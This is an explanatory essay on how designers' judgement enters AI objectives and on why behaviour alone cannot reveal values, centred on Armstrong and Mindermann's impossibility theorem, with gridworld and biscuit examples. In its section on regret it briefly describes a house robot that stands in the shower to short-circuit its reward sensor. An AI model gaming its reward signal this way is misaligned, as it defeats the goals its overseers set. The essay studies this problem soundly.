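# How designers' judgement enters AI objectives, and whether a search for values converges without it

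## What an objective is, and who decides it

An AI system's objective is whatever its builders train or instruct it to achieve, such as winning at chess, keeping a vat of bacteria productive, or giving answers that people find helpful. Some builders write the objective as a formula. Others have the system learn it from records of what people do or from people's opinions of its output. People still choose the data and decide how to turn it into an objective, even though a learned objective can look neutral because it seems to come from the data alone. *Designer judgement* is any choice by the builders that changes which values the system ends up pursuing, whether or not they notice making it.

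Two questions about designers' judgement underlie much of the work on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. The first is what a search for values would arrive at if nobody guided it, and the second is where the guidance enters when somebody does. Most of the terms for discussing both come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to get as much numerical reward as it can.

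### A reward, a policy and a small board

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give a standard example in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence. An agent, the general word for whatever does the choosing, stands on a board four squares wide and three high, with one square blocked. It starts in the bottom left corner and can move up, down, left or right. The top right corner gives a reward of +1, the square just below it gives −1, and reaching either one ends the run. Every other square gives −0.04. The agent moves in the direction it chose eight times in ten and sideways the other two.

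The *reward function* is the rule that gives each square a number. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every square the agent might be in, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. For instance, an agent that reaches the good exit after ten steps collects a total reward of 1 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.6.

Now change only the −0.04, and leave the board, the exits and the odds of slipping as they are. Russell and Norvig work out what the best policy becomes:

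| Reward for each ordinary square | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| below −1.6284 | heads for the nearest exit, even the one that pays −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | takes the shortest route to +1 and risks slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | takes the long way round to avoid that risk |
| between −0.0221 and 0 | takes no risk at all, even if that means walking into a wall again and again |
| above 0 | avoids both exits for ever |

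Nothing about the board determines which row is right. The number represents how much a moment's delay matters compared with the chance of disaster, and whoever sets it is making that judgement.

### Three routes to an objective

The oldest way to give an AI an objective is to write the reward function by hand. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe an office robot that collects empty drink cans. It earns +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and a person has to rescue it. They advise rewarding the thing wanted and not the steps towards it, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. This advice is sound, but it doesn't determine how large the penalty for a rescue should be. At −3, one rescue cancels the reward for three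 cans, and an office whose staff hate fetching the robot might have preferred −30.

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. The philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) describes one version in which a system watches a single expert do a task, such as moving a robotic arm, and another in which it studies the behaviour of many people in a large dataset. On the board, someone who knew the rewards at the two exits and saw the agent follow the policy in the table's second row from every square could conclude that the penalty for an ordinary square is between 0.0850 and 0.4278. This conclusion holds only if the agent plans perfectly. A reckless agent might follow the same policy with quite different rewards, and an impossibility theorem shows that observers cannot tell the two cases apart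 from behaviour alone.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way of training chatbots. People look at two outputs and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those picks, using an assumed formula that links a person's answers to the values behind them. The reward model then supplies the reward while the chatbot trains. Nobody has to define a good answer, but the method relies on people preferring good answers. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that alignment methods tend to treat preferences as values in concrete form, an assumption that philosophers increasingly doubt. For example, a rater who picks the more flattering of two answers has shown a preference but may not value flattery.

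### How to load a value, and which value to load

Gabriel splits the alignment problem into two parts. The technical part is how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values, if any, to encode. A team could do well at one and badly at the other. For example, it could build a machine that reliably pursues a foolish goal, or agree on an admirable goal that nobody knows how to encode.

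Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", the idea that engineers can solve the technical part first and load whatever values they like afterwards. A reinforcement learner maximises a total, and so do some moral theories, most famously utilitarianism, which tells people to produce the greatest happiness overall. Other theories require only that everyone have enough. Some give people rights that no amount of benefit to others can override, and it may be hard to guarantee that a system built to maximise will respect such rights. Kantian and contractualist theories require an agent to understand what a reason is before it acts at all. So a team that picks reinforcement learning for engineering reasons may have made some moralities easier to load than others without deciding to. Gabriel presents this only as a possibility. He allows that the simple thesis may survive as a design goal,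 because methods that stay open to many values are worth having, but people would have to build them that way on purpose.

Having an AI learn its values from people still requires normative judgements. If it copies a moral expert, someone has to choose the expert, and if it learns from everybody, someone has to decide whether to include people who are plainly cruel. Gabriel's underlying point is an old one, that facts about what people do or believe are never enough to establish what anyone ought to do, because those people could be mistaken.

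In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) review 172 papers published up to November 2023. They found that the field leans towards the technical problem of learning rewards, while normative work was rarer and mostly conceptual. They accept that splitting alignment into these two parts helps narrow a research project, but object that the split hides how much each part constrains the other.

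### How much guidance is guidance

An *unguided value search* is a learning or reasoning process meant to arrive at values without labels, examples or assumptions that indicate which values are right. Such a search is harder to build than to define, because it has to run on some material, consider some range of answers and stop at some point, and each of these can affect the result even when nobody has told the system what is good.

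The training material is the most visible of these choices. Norms of good conduct vary, so bluntness passes for honesty in some settings, while people in others expect indirectness and care for the listener's standing. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, point out that a system trained on only one such setting will come across as rude or obtuse in another, though its builders may never have written any code about manners.

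The prior, meaning whatever the search treats as likely before it has any evidence, is less visible. The clearest result on priors concerns images, so it applies to values only by analogy. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) studies programs that try to discover, without labels, the separate factors behind a set of images, such as an object's shape and position. It proves that for any set of independent factors, infinitely many scrambled sets, each mixing all the true factors together, would produce exactly the same images. A program given only the images cannot distinguish the true set from the scrambled ones, so if it favours one, that preference comes from assumptions about the model and the data.

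A search over reward functions can also return only one kind of answer: a rule that scores each situation with a number and adds up the numbers. If people care about a right that no sum should outweigh, the search can at best approximate it, no matter how long it runs or how good the data is.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that the stopping rule can matter more than the starting point. In *Values determined by “stopping” properties* (2018), he considers procedures that improve a person's values step by step until the person no longer wants any change. Because such a rule checks only the final state, it would accept lotus-eaters, people so absorbed in pleasure that they have no wish to leave it. Armstrong uses a two-player game to show how a series of small improvements can end badly. Each player gains a little by undercutting the other, but repeated undercutting reduces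 both players' winnings to almost nothing. His main remedy is a penalty for ending up too far from present human values. The penalty may well be wise, but it also guides the outcome, and somebody has to decide how large it should be.

The last place guidance can enter is the test people use to decide whether a search has worked. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, running every method with 50 random seeds (a seed fixes the chance element in training), and found that the seed and the tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some runs came out well, but the researchers found no way to identify them without the true labels. A project that trained without labels and then used labels to choose its best run would therefore still have relied on guidance. Two years later, in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020),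 they still saw no reliable way to choose the settings without supervision, though they mentioned attempts that used only a few labels or judged models by their stability.

The amount of guidance therefore varies by method. Copying one chosen moral expert takes a lot, and inferring values from the recorded behaviour of millions of people takes less. Gabriel also discusses a method that takes even less, in which many artificial agents interact in a simulated society and the builders keep the ones that seem most moral. Even there, the builders have to judge which agents seem most moral. A claim that any of these searches is unguided must therefore hold for the whole procedure, including how the builders chose what to keep, and not just for the training step.

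### Settling, agreeing and being sensible

People who hope that a search for values would converge may be hoping for any of three things. They may hope that the search settles, so that running it longer changes nothing. They may hope that searches from different starting points settle on the same values, which is what *convergence* properly means. Or they may hope that the search settles on sensible values.

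The board gives a case in which the first two hold with mathematical certainty and the third is wide open. *Value iteration*, a standard method for finding the best policy, begins with an arbitrary guess U(s) at how much reward an agent can expect from each square s onwards, and then applies the same update to every square again and again:

U(s) ← R(s) + γ · max over actions a of [ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′) ]

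The new value of a square is its own reward R(s) plus γ times the average value of the squares that might come next, weighted by their probabilities P under the best available action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Russell and Norvig show that if two people start from different guesses, each update shrinks the largest gap between their values to at most γ times its former size. With γ at 0.9, ten updates leave no more than about 35% of the original gap. So whenever γ is below 1, the search converges to the same values from any starting guess.

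If each ordinary square instead gives a reward of +0.04 rather than −0.04, and γ is 0.99, staying on the board forever is worth 0.04 / (1 − 0.99) = 4, while the good exit is worth 1. Value iteration converges as reliably as before, but now to a policy of never exiting. That policy is a failure if the builders wanted the agent to reach the exit, and a success if they wanted it to stay on the board like a night watchman. The convergence proof is the same in both cases, so it can't show which one the builders wanted.

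People arguing about human values often overlook this distinction. Leibo and colleagues say that much writing on AI alignment relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with a single, correct set of values. "Single" and "correct" are separate claims. Leibo and colleagues doubt the first and regard the whole axiom as optional, much as geometers can adopt or drop Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill separate the claims more explicitly in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), where they ask whether moral agreement would be widespread and, separately, whether it would be accurate. They observe that modern people who see moral progress in history are judging it by modern values, which the same history produced, so the trend would naturally look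 good to them.

Judging whether a search for values has ended somewhere sensible requires a standard, and choosing that standard is itself a value judgement. In the discussion under his post on stopping rules, Armstrong proposed using present values, arguing that if the destination is good, people should be able to tell now that it is at least acceptable. One reader objected that values far from today's are not necessarily bad. He would not mind his descendants dropping literature and democracy for something incomprehensible, as long as they were happy and suffered little. A moral realist, who holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can reject Armstrong's test because the true morality might horrify people today.

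Delegating the choice of standard to another procedure does not remove the need to make that choice. In *Why we need a theory of human values*, Armstrong describes an extreme situation in which several reasonable methods for working out what people value give different answers. A higher method would have to choose between them, and should choose the one that best matches human values. But to do so, it would already need a definition of human values, which the methods were supposed to supply.

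## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone values

On the small board, inverse reinforcement learning gave a usable answer only by assuming that the agent planned perfectly. Real people don't, so a system that learns from them must work out both what they want and how they turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation can separate the two. They also argued that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy for such problems, doesn't help here. This second argument is longer than the one-line impossibility proof and easier to dispute.

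### Wants, planning and a cupboard of biscuits

Suppose Ana eats biscuits in the evening whenever there are some in the cupboard. When there are none, she eats an apple and does not walk to the shop. A household robot does her shopping and has watched her long enough to predict what she will eat on any night. Should it buy biscuits?

Two accounts of what Ana values fit everything she does. She may like biscuits best, then apples, but not think biscuits are worth a walk, in which case the robot should keep the cupboard full. Or she may prefer to eat apples but be unable to resist biscuits within reach, in which case the robot should stop buying them.

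Armstrong and Mindermann write π for Ana's policy and R for her reward function, which here scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1. They add a planner p, which takes in a reward function and puts out a policy, so it contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with π if

p(R) = π

which means that someone with those wants and that way of planning would behave exactly as Ana does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, and also knows how the world responds to each action. This is a generous assumption, and it makes the result stronger. If the robot can already predict every choice Ana would make, then watching her for longer adds nothing.

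Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward function giving everything the same number makes every behaviour optimal, and that rescaling all the rewards doesn't change how an agent behaves. Armstrong and Mindermann regard rescaling as harmless because it preserves the order of the person's preferences. More observation can resolve some other ambiguities, as when an observer watches the same perfect planner on several boards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that for one assumed kind of planner, behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. New environments don't help in the same way when the planner is unknown, because Ana has the same weaknesses in all of them.

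### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. Their proof, which they call trivial, defines p as the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π for any R.

Ana's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. She might want biscuits, or apples, or the end of wheat farming, and for each of these goals some planner would produce her actual suppers. Her behaviour does restrict the planner slightly, since p must produce π from at least one reward function.

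Three of the compatible pairs reproduce the behaviour without explaining it, so Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

| Pair | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | ignores the reward and does what Ana does |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever Ana does, 0 for anything else | picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever Ana does, 0 for anything else | picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

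Under the indifferent reading, Ana wants nothing, so a robot has nothing to help her with. Under the greedy reading, she is perfectly rational and collects the full point every time, so a robot that accepted this reading would never find a mistake to correct. Under the anti-greedy reading, she is perfectly irrational and does what she most dislikes in every situation, so a robot that believed this would try to stop her doing anything she currently does.

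The reversal that turns the greedy pair into the anti-greedy pair works on any other pair too. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward it receives and then does what p would do, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

One explanation of Ana's choices is that she likes biscuits best, with a reward of 1 for biscuits, 0.5 for an apple and 0 for a walk to the shop. A planner that picks the highest reward chooses biscuits over an apple when both are in the house, and an apple over the walk when there are no biscuits. A planner that picks the lowest reward makes the same choices if the rewards are reversed to −1, −0.5 and 0. But a robot that used the reversed rewards to decide what is best for Ana would choose the walk.

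### The three-button agent

Armstrong makes the point informally with a much simpler agent, H. H can press two buttons, B0 and B1, and an outsider controls a third button, X. H starts by pressing B0 every turn. Each time the outsider presses X, H switches to its other button, and after a large number of turns, H shuts off. That is H's whole program, so an observer who knows it knows everything about H.

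Suppose H runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the sixth. H presses B0 on the first six turns and B1 on the last four. If H wants B0 pressed, it scored 6 out of 10, and X acted like coercive brain surgery. If H wants B1 pressed, it scored 4, and X released it from an annoying social obligation. If H wants B0 pressed before X and B1 after, it scored 10, and X only changed which button gave it pleasure. One reader of Armstrong's post asked why he had picked these rewards when a reward for the total number of presses would fit as well.

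Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same reasoning to advertising. A system might show someone a manipulative advert, see them buy the product, and conclude that they really like it. Another observer might say that the advert overrode what the person wanted. Both would predict the same purchases, so further sales data wouldn't settle the disagreement.

Another reader argued that biology could decide the question, because if pressing X lowers H's evolutionary fitness, then X has damaged H, and observers should trust what H wanted before. This assumes that what an agent wants is roughly what helps it survive and reproduce. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a related proposal, which treats human biases as sensible behaviour for the environment in which people evolved. They reject its premise because human goals are not the same as what evolution selects for. For example, someone who chooses to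 have no children is not necessarily making a mistake.

### What a wrong guess could cost

The theorem would matter less if a machine could act tolerably whatever the person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The result concerns *regret*, the amount by which an agent's reward falls short of the best it could have had.

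Everitt and colleagues study an agent that sees a reward signal which may be wrong. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward reading whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but its observations are also consistent with the shower reading being right and the cake reading being faulty. They prove that if any true reward and any corruption of it are possible, the agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could suffer, whatever the agent does.

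The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. With rewards between 0 and 1, the mirror world gives 1 − r wherever the original gives r, and its corruption differs in just such a way that the agent sees the same readings in both. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in them. If it earns a true total of G over t steps in the original, it earns t − G in the mirror. Let M be the highest total anyone could earn in the original and m the lowest. The highest possible total in the mirror is then t − m, so the two regrets are

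M − G in the original, and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror.

The two losses add up to M − m, which is the most any policy could lose in that world, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Choosing the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

Ana's robot is the simplest case of the bound, with one situation and two actions. The robot must either buy biscuits or not. One of these is worth +1 to her and the other −1, but the robot doesn't know which. If it commits to one action, it may get −1 where +1 was available, a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, it gets 0 on average, so its expected regret is 1 whichever she wants, exactly half the worst case. No other probability of buying gives a lower worst-case regret. Buying with probability q gives an expected regret of 2(1 − q) if she wants biscuits and 2q if she doesn't. These add up to 2, so the larger is never below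 1.

The robot needs the coin because, if limited to fixed choices, it would risk the full regret of 2. Everitt and colleagues let policies use chance, while Armstrong and Mindermann define policies as fixed choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's introduction describes the potential regret as near-maximal, although the bound guarantees only half the maximum.

The paper extends the result to values by treating the person's planner as the faulty channel, since it turns a hidden reward into behaviour that may badly misrepresent it. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, thought this step took little work and contained little that was new, and recommended emphasising simplicity instead.

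A bound on the worst case also doesn't show how likely the worst case is. The proof gives the mirror world as much weight as the original, even if it is one in which Ana hates everything she has ever chosen. Most people would give that possibility almost no weight. The obvious justification that assumes nothing about Ana is that it explains her choices in a needlessly complicated way.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

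Scientists often face this kind of problem. Infinitely many rules fit the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, and people choose doubling because it is simple. A *simplicity prior* expresses this preference mathematically by favouring explanations with lower *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers usually get around impossibility results of this type by adding such a prior.

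They show that it fails here by turning any explanation into a degenerate one. Take the shortest program that produces some compatible pair (p, R). Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward, which yields π. Then add instructions to wrap π in a planner that ignores its input, and to attach a reward function of 0. The result is a program for the indifferent pair, and the extra instructions are short and the same whatever pair came first. If c is the most that these additions can cost, then

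K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every compatible pair, where K stands for complexity. This includes the simplest pair of all, so the indifferent pair is within c of the minimum. The greedy pair needs only a rule that scores 1 for whatever π would do and a loop that finds the highest score. The anti-greedy pair needs two minus signs on top of that.

Those two minus signs also turn the sensible account of Ana, whatever it may be, into its exact opposite, so these two accounts also differ by at most c. Simplicity may therefore not even be enough to tell whether Ana wants something or wants to avoid it.

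These two results are proved for a fixed programming language and a fixed constant c. But the length of a program depends on the language, and the paper concedes that the claim is plainly false in some languages. Someone could design a language that represents the sensible pair by the single symbol 0 and needs enormous programs for all the others. The paper therefore restricts the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above add at most c to a program's length, for a c that seems intuitively low enough, and it describes the resulting claims about human behaviour as semi-formal. The restriction is easy to accept for ordinary languages, which can all express a loop or a minus sign briefly. A language designed to favour the sensible pair would not help an unguided search either, because its designer would already have to know which pair was sensible.

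The size of c is a more serious worry. In the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. Two pairs could have "comparable" complexity in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense and still differ greatly in probability. A NIPS reviewer raised a similar complaint about the submitted draft and asked for upper limits on the constant. For the reversed pair, at least, the constant should be small, and it isn't clear which pair would be simpler. Engineers use both reward maximisation and cost minimisation. In a language built around maximising rewards, the reversed pair might need extra bits for its minus signs, but in one built around minimising costs, the sensible pair might need them instead.

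Changing the measure of simplicity may not solve the problem. A measure that counted running time might penalise the greedy pair, which is short but slow because its planner has to call π once for every possible action. But the indifferent pair calls π only once, and in an appendix Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that it remains among the simplest under two such measures. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also remain among the simplest if the planner can read the program that computes the reward.

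Limiting only the reward's complexity fails because the indifferent pair has the simplest reward possible, and limiting only the planner's complexity fails because the greedy pair's planner is just a search for the highest number. Some people have suggested that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate pairs but allow mixtures of them, such as a pair that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest. In a note introducing Armstrong's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly generalise to every technique used in machine learning to favour simple models, though he still takes it as a sign that those techniques would fail too.

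### Is the sensible explanation really the complicated one?

A simplicity prior could still succeed if the sensible pair were the simplest, or very nearly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't, but they have no proof of this. They call the claim an informal conjecture and explain that formally defining "sensible" would come close to solving the whole problem.

Their main reason is that human irrationality takes a great deal of detail to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A planner has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and each product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible pair must contain this much detail for every bias in every situation, while the greedy pair can leave it out because it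 includes no biases for Ana.

They add that these details depend on who is judging. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also change what people say about their own values. So someone who splits Ana's behaviour into wants and mistakes adds information about their own culture and history that her behaviour does not contain. Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule to make this split, some for a very long time, and have not found one. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this failure as suggestive evidence, not proof.

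These reasons show that the sensible pair is complicated, but its program could still be the shortest one available. If Ana's brain contains something like a set of wants and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour might represent exactly those parts. The degenerate pairs are built from π, so they would then contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer than it.

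To close the gap, Armstrong and Mindermann must assume that the sensible pair contains information that the behaviour lacks. The best candidate is the size of Ana's mistakes. The sensible pair determines how far she falls short of her own wants in each situation, and a list of her actions doesn't. If a short program could calculate those shortfalls from her actions, the sensible pair could still be as simple as the behaviour. Nobody has found such a program, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. The NIPS reviewer who had asked for limits on the constant called the assumption about extra information strong and unjustified in the draft, but raised the paper's score after reading Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation. Another reviewer complained that the paper made claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people.

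The same argument seems to apply to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and this split also has degenerate versions, such as empty starting conditions with laws that list everything that ever happens. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. One difference is that a physicist who only wants predictions can use any split that predicts correctly, while Ana's robot needs the right split to help her. Physicists can also set up new starting conditions in a laboratory and see what happens. The robot has no such experiment left to run, because it already knows what Ana would do in every situation. These differences make the problem of values harder, but they don't prove that the sensible pair is the longer one.

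If the conjecture is false, a simplicity prior might discard the degenerate pairs. The reversed pair would remain, because the argument for it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

### Could a few obvious assumptions be enough?

Several readers of Armstrong's post thought a little common sense would solve the problem. One proposed requiring the reward function to be simple and the planner to be good at achieving it. This would exclude the indifferent pair, which achieves nothing, and the anti-greedy pair, which achieves the opposite of what its reward function favours. The reader expected the remaining answers to be saner, though perhaps still subtly wrong. The same reader then noticed that such a rule tends to pick out simple by-products of behaviour, such as the increase in disorder when people turn food and fuel into waste heat, which few people value.

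Another reader gave the example of picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich rather than stabbing himself. He thought the reversed account could be discarded because it implied that he wanted to be stabbed. Almost everyone would agree with him because they already believe people don't want to be stabbed. The observation by itself is just as compatible with someone who wants to be stabbed and is very bad at making it happen.

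Armstrong replied that any particular wrong answer is easy to exclude. Assuming that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational removes all three degenerate pairs. Assuming that one apparent preference is genuine removes the reversal of the sensible pair. But he expects a huge number of other wrong reward functions to remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and removing them takes more and more information. By the time the list of exclusions is long enough, he argued, its writers have in effect written the right reward function by hand. The reader was not convinced, and thought a modest set of labelled examples might generalise to new cases. Neither tested this, and the theorem doesn't settle it, because it applies only when there are no such assumptions.

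Assuming competence can also be wrong. Ana eats biscuits whenever she can, so a system that assumed she was competent would conclude that she wants to eat them, even if she is trying to give them up. One participant in the discussion asked what would follow if human actions were making the future worse than random actions would. In that case, the system might conclude that people wanted the bad future.

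Even correctly assuming that someone is competent may leave much of what they value unknown. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning but whose average loss from suboptimal choices shrinks towards zero. In general, such a person's behaviour reveals only the preferred action in each situation. The robot would learn that Ana prefers biscuits to apples but not by how much, so it couldn't tell whether she would give up biscuits to save a little money. It could learn more with stronger assumptions about how people make errors. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how much ambiguity the common models of behaviour leave, and how far a real person can depart from each model before it gives false answers.

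### Looking inside the brain

A forum user called Veedrac objected that Armstrong's result might not extend to physical brains. Armstrong had shown that simplicity can't separate a planner and reward function, (p, R), from their negatives, (−p, −R). Veedrac wrote that Armstrong had not shown the same for a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome and one who perversely pursues a bad one. A minus sign adds almost no complexity to a mathematical object, but reversing a brain might add more. If pleasure and pain work differently in the brain, and are not just the same quantity with opposite signs, the two people might differ in ways that a scientist could find.

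Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, argued that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation an observer chooses for some purpose, not a fact about the world. On this view, a scan of Ana's brain would add facts about Ana, but someone would still have to decide which of them count as her wants. The three-button agent supports this view, since an observer can read its entire program and still not know whether X frees it or coerces it. But this agent is so simple that it may have no wants to find, and a human brain could contain much better clues to what a person wants.

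Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that looking inside an agent might help. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only four tens could beat. Bob is very unlikely to have them, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to win Bob's affection by letting him win a large pot, and have judged from his confidence that he has the four tens. Her rewards in the two cases are exact negatives of each other. Unlike the reversed account of Ana, both accounts of Alice describe a sensible person, with a different aim and a different way of reading the game in each.

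Alice's call doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but her reasoning might. Armstrong and Mindermann write two possible versions of that reasoning as short programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. Anyone reading the programs would say at once which Alice wants the money, because the programs contain labels such as "probability of winning" and the reader trusts them to mean what they appear to mean. Neurons have no labels, so a scientist who wanted to read Alice's brain in this way would first have to establish which activity represents her chance of winning and which represents wanting to win.

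Veedrac's objection therefore somewhat weakens the claim that the symmetry is perfect, because physical evidence about pleasure and pain could make the reversed account of Ana much less natural than the sensible one. To use that evidence, a system would still need to assume that people generally want pleasure and want to avoid pain. This is a very safe assumption about what people value, but neither the scan nor the behaviour supplies it.

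### Hume's gap and how people cross it

Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise. In their version, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". The probabilities show where the premise has to go. To calculate how likely Ana's behaviour would be if she had a certain reward function, an observer has to average over all the planners she might have:

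P(π | R) = Σ over planners p of [ P(π | R, p) · P(p) ]

The last term, P(p), is how likely each planner was before anyone observed Ana. Her behaviour can't supply it, and the expression is undefined without it.

The parallel with Hume is not exact. His gap is between facts and what people should do, while a reward function is meant to describe what one person wants, which many philosophers would count as another fact. Gabriel's point that people's values could be mistaken was closer to Hume's. Armstrong and Mindermann's gap arises before the question of whether people's values are right, because behaviour doesn't determine what those values are.

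People do judge one another's wants and weaknesses every day, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that human observers must share some assumptions not learned from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong adds that humans instinctively interpret each other in much the same way, which makes the interpretation feel like an objective fact. A designer who looks at Ana and sees a woman trying to cut down on biscuits may not notice having assumed anything.

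Later research has largely turned to which assumptions to make. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that many pairs fit the same behaviour and that a preference for simplicity can't generally find the true one. It proposes training on tasks where the rewards are already known. Armstrong, too, wrote in his post that he wanted to make inverse reinforcement learning work, and that this meant finding a way around his own theorem.

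## The assumptions that let a system infer values

Most attempts to get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem begin by assuming that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they pick better options more often than worse ones but sometimes slip. The standard formula, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality, is

P(a) ∝ exp(β · R(a))

The chance of picking option a rises with its reward R(a), and β controls how steeply. Someone with a β of 0 picks at random, someone with a very high β almost always picks the best option, and someone with a negative β tends to pick what they like least. When a choice has later consequences, as on the small board, R(a) becomes the total reward the person can expect after choosing a.

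### One record of choices, three answers

Joe has tea on 80% of mornings and coffee on the other 20%, and both are always in the house. Dividing his probability of tea by his probability of coffee gives

exp(β · [R(tea) − R(coffee)]) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

β · [R(tea) − R(coffee)] = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

Joe's behaviour determines only this product. To find out how much more he likes tea, an observer has to supply β.

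| Assumed β | Inferred gap between tea and coffee | What it implies about Joe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | clearly prefers tea but is careless |
| 10 | 0.14 | slightly prefers tea and is careful |
| −1 | −1.39 | prefers coffee and usually gets it wrong |

Observing Joe's breakfasts for another ten years would make the 80% more exact but wouldn't eliminate any of the rows. Different assumptions about his slips also change the answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a variant in which people follow the formula 90% of the time and choose at random otherwise. In a hundred mornings, Joe would have tea by accident on five and coffee by accident on five. That leaves 75 deliberate teas and 15 deliberate coffees, so with β at 1 the gap is ln 5, or 1.61. The survey also notes that leaving β out of the formula amounts to setting it to 1.

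The difference between the first two rows is often harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that a learner with the wrong positive β still ranks every policy correctly, because the error only rescales the rewards. The theorem doesn't cover the third row, where β is negative and the ranking reverses, so somebody has to assume that Joe is trying to get what he likes.

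The scale does matter if β varies. Suppose Joe is half asleep at breakfast, with a β of 1, and wide awake at lunch, with a β of 10, and that he picks soup over salad 80% of the time. The real gaps in value are 1.39 for the drinks and 0.14 for the food. A system that used one β for both would infer that he cares equally about the two choices, and might give up his tea to get him soup.

Joe's slips reveal how strong his preference is. Ana takes the biscuits every time, so the ratio in the formula is infinite and no finite gap fits. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes perfectly consistent experts from its framework because some randomness makes the reward identifiable. Systematic mistakes can also help, if the observer knows what they are. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever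 of two rewards is larger, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which does reveal her preference.

### What else people add

The formula contains one assumption about how people choose. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) lists several other kinds. Some come from the theory of mind that people share, their everyday understanding of what others feel and want. One example, which few people would think to write down, is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad.

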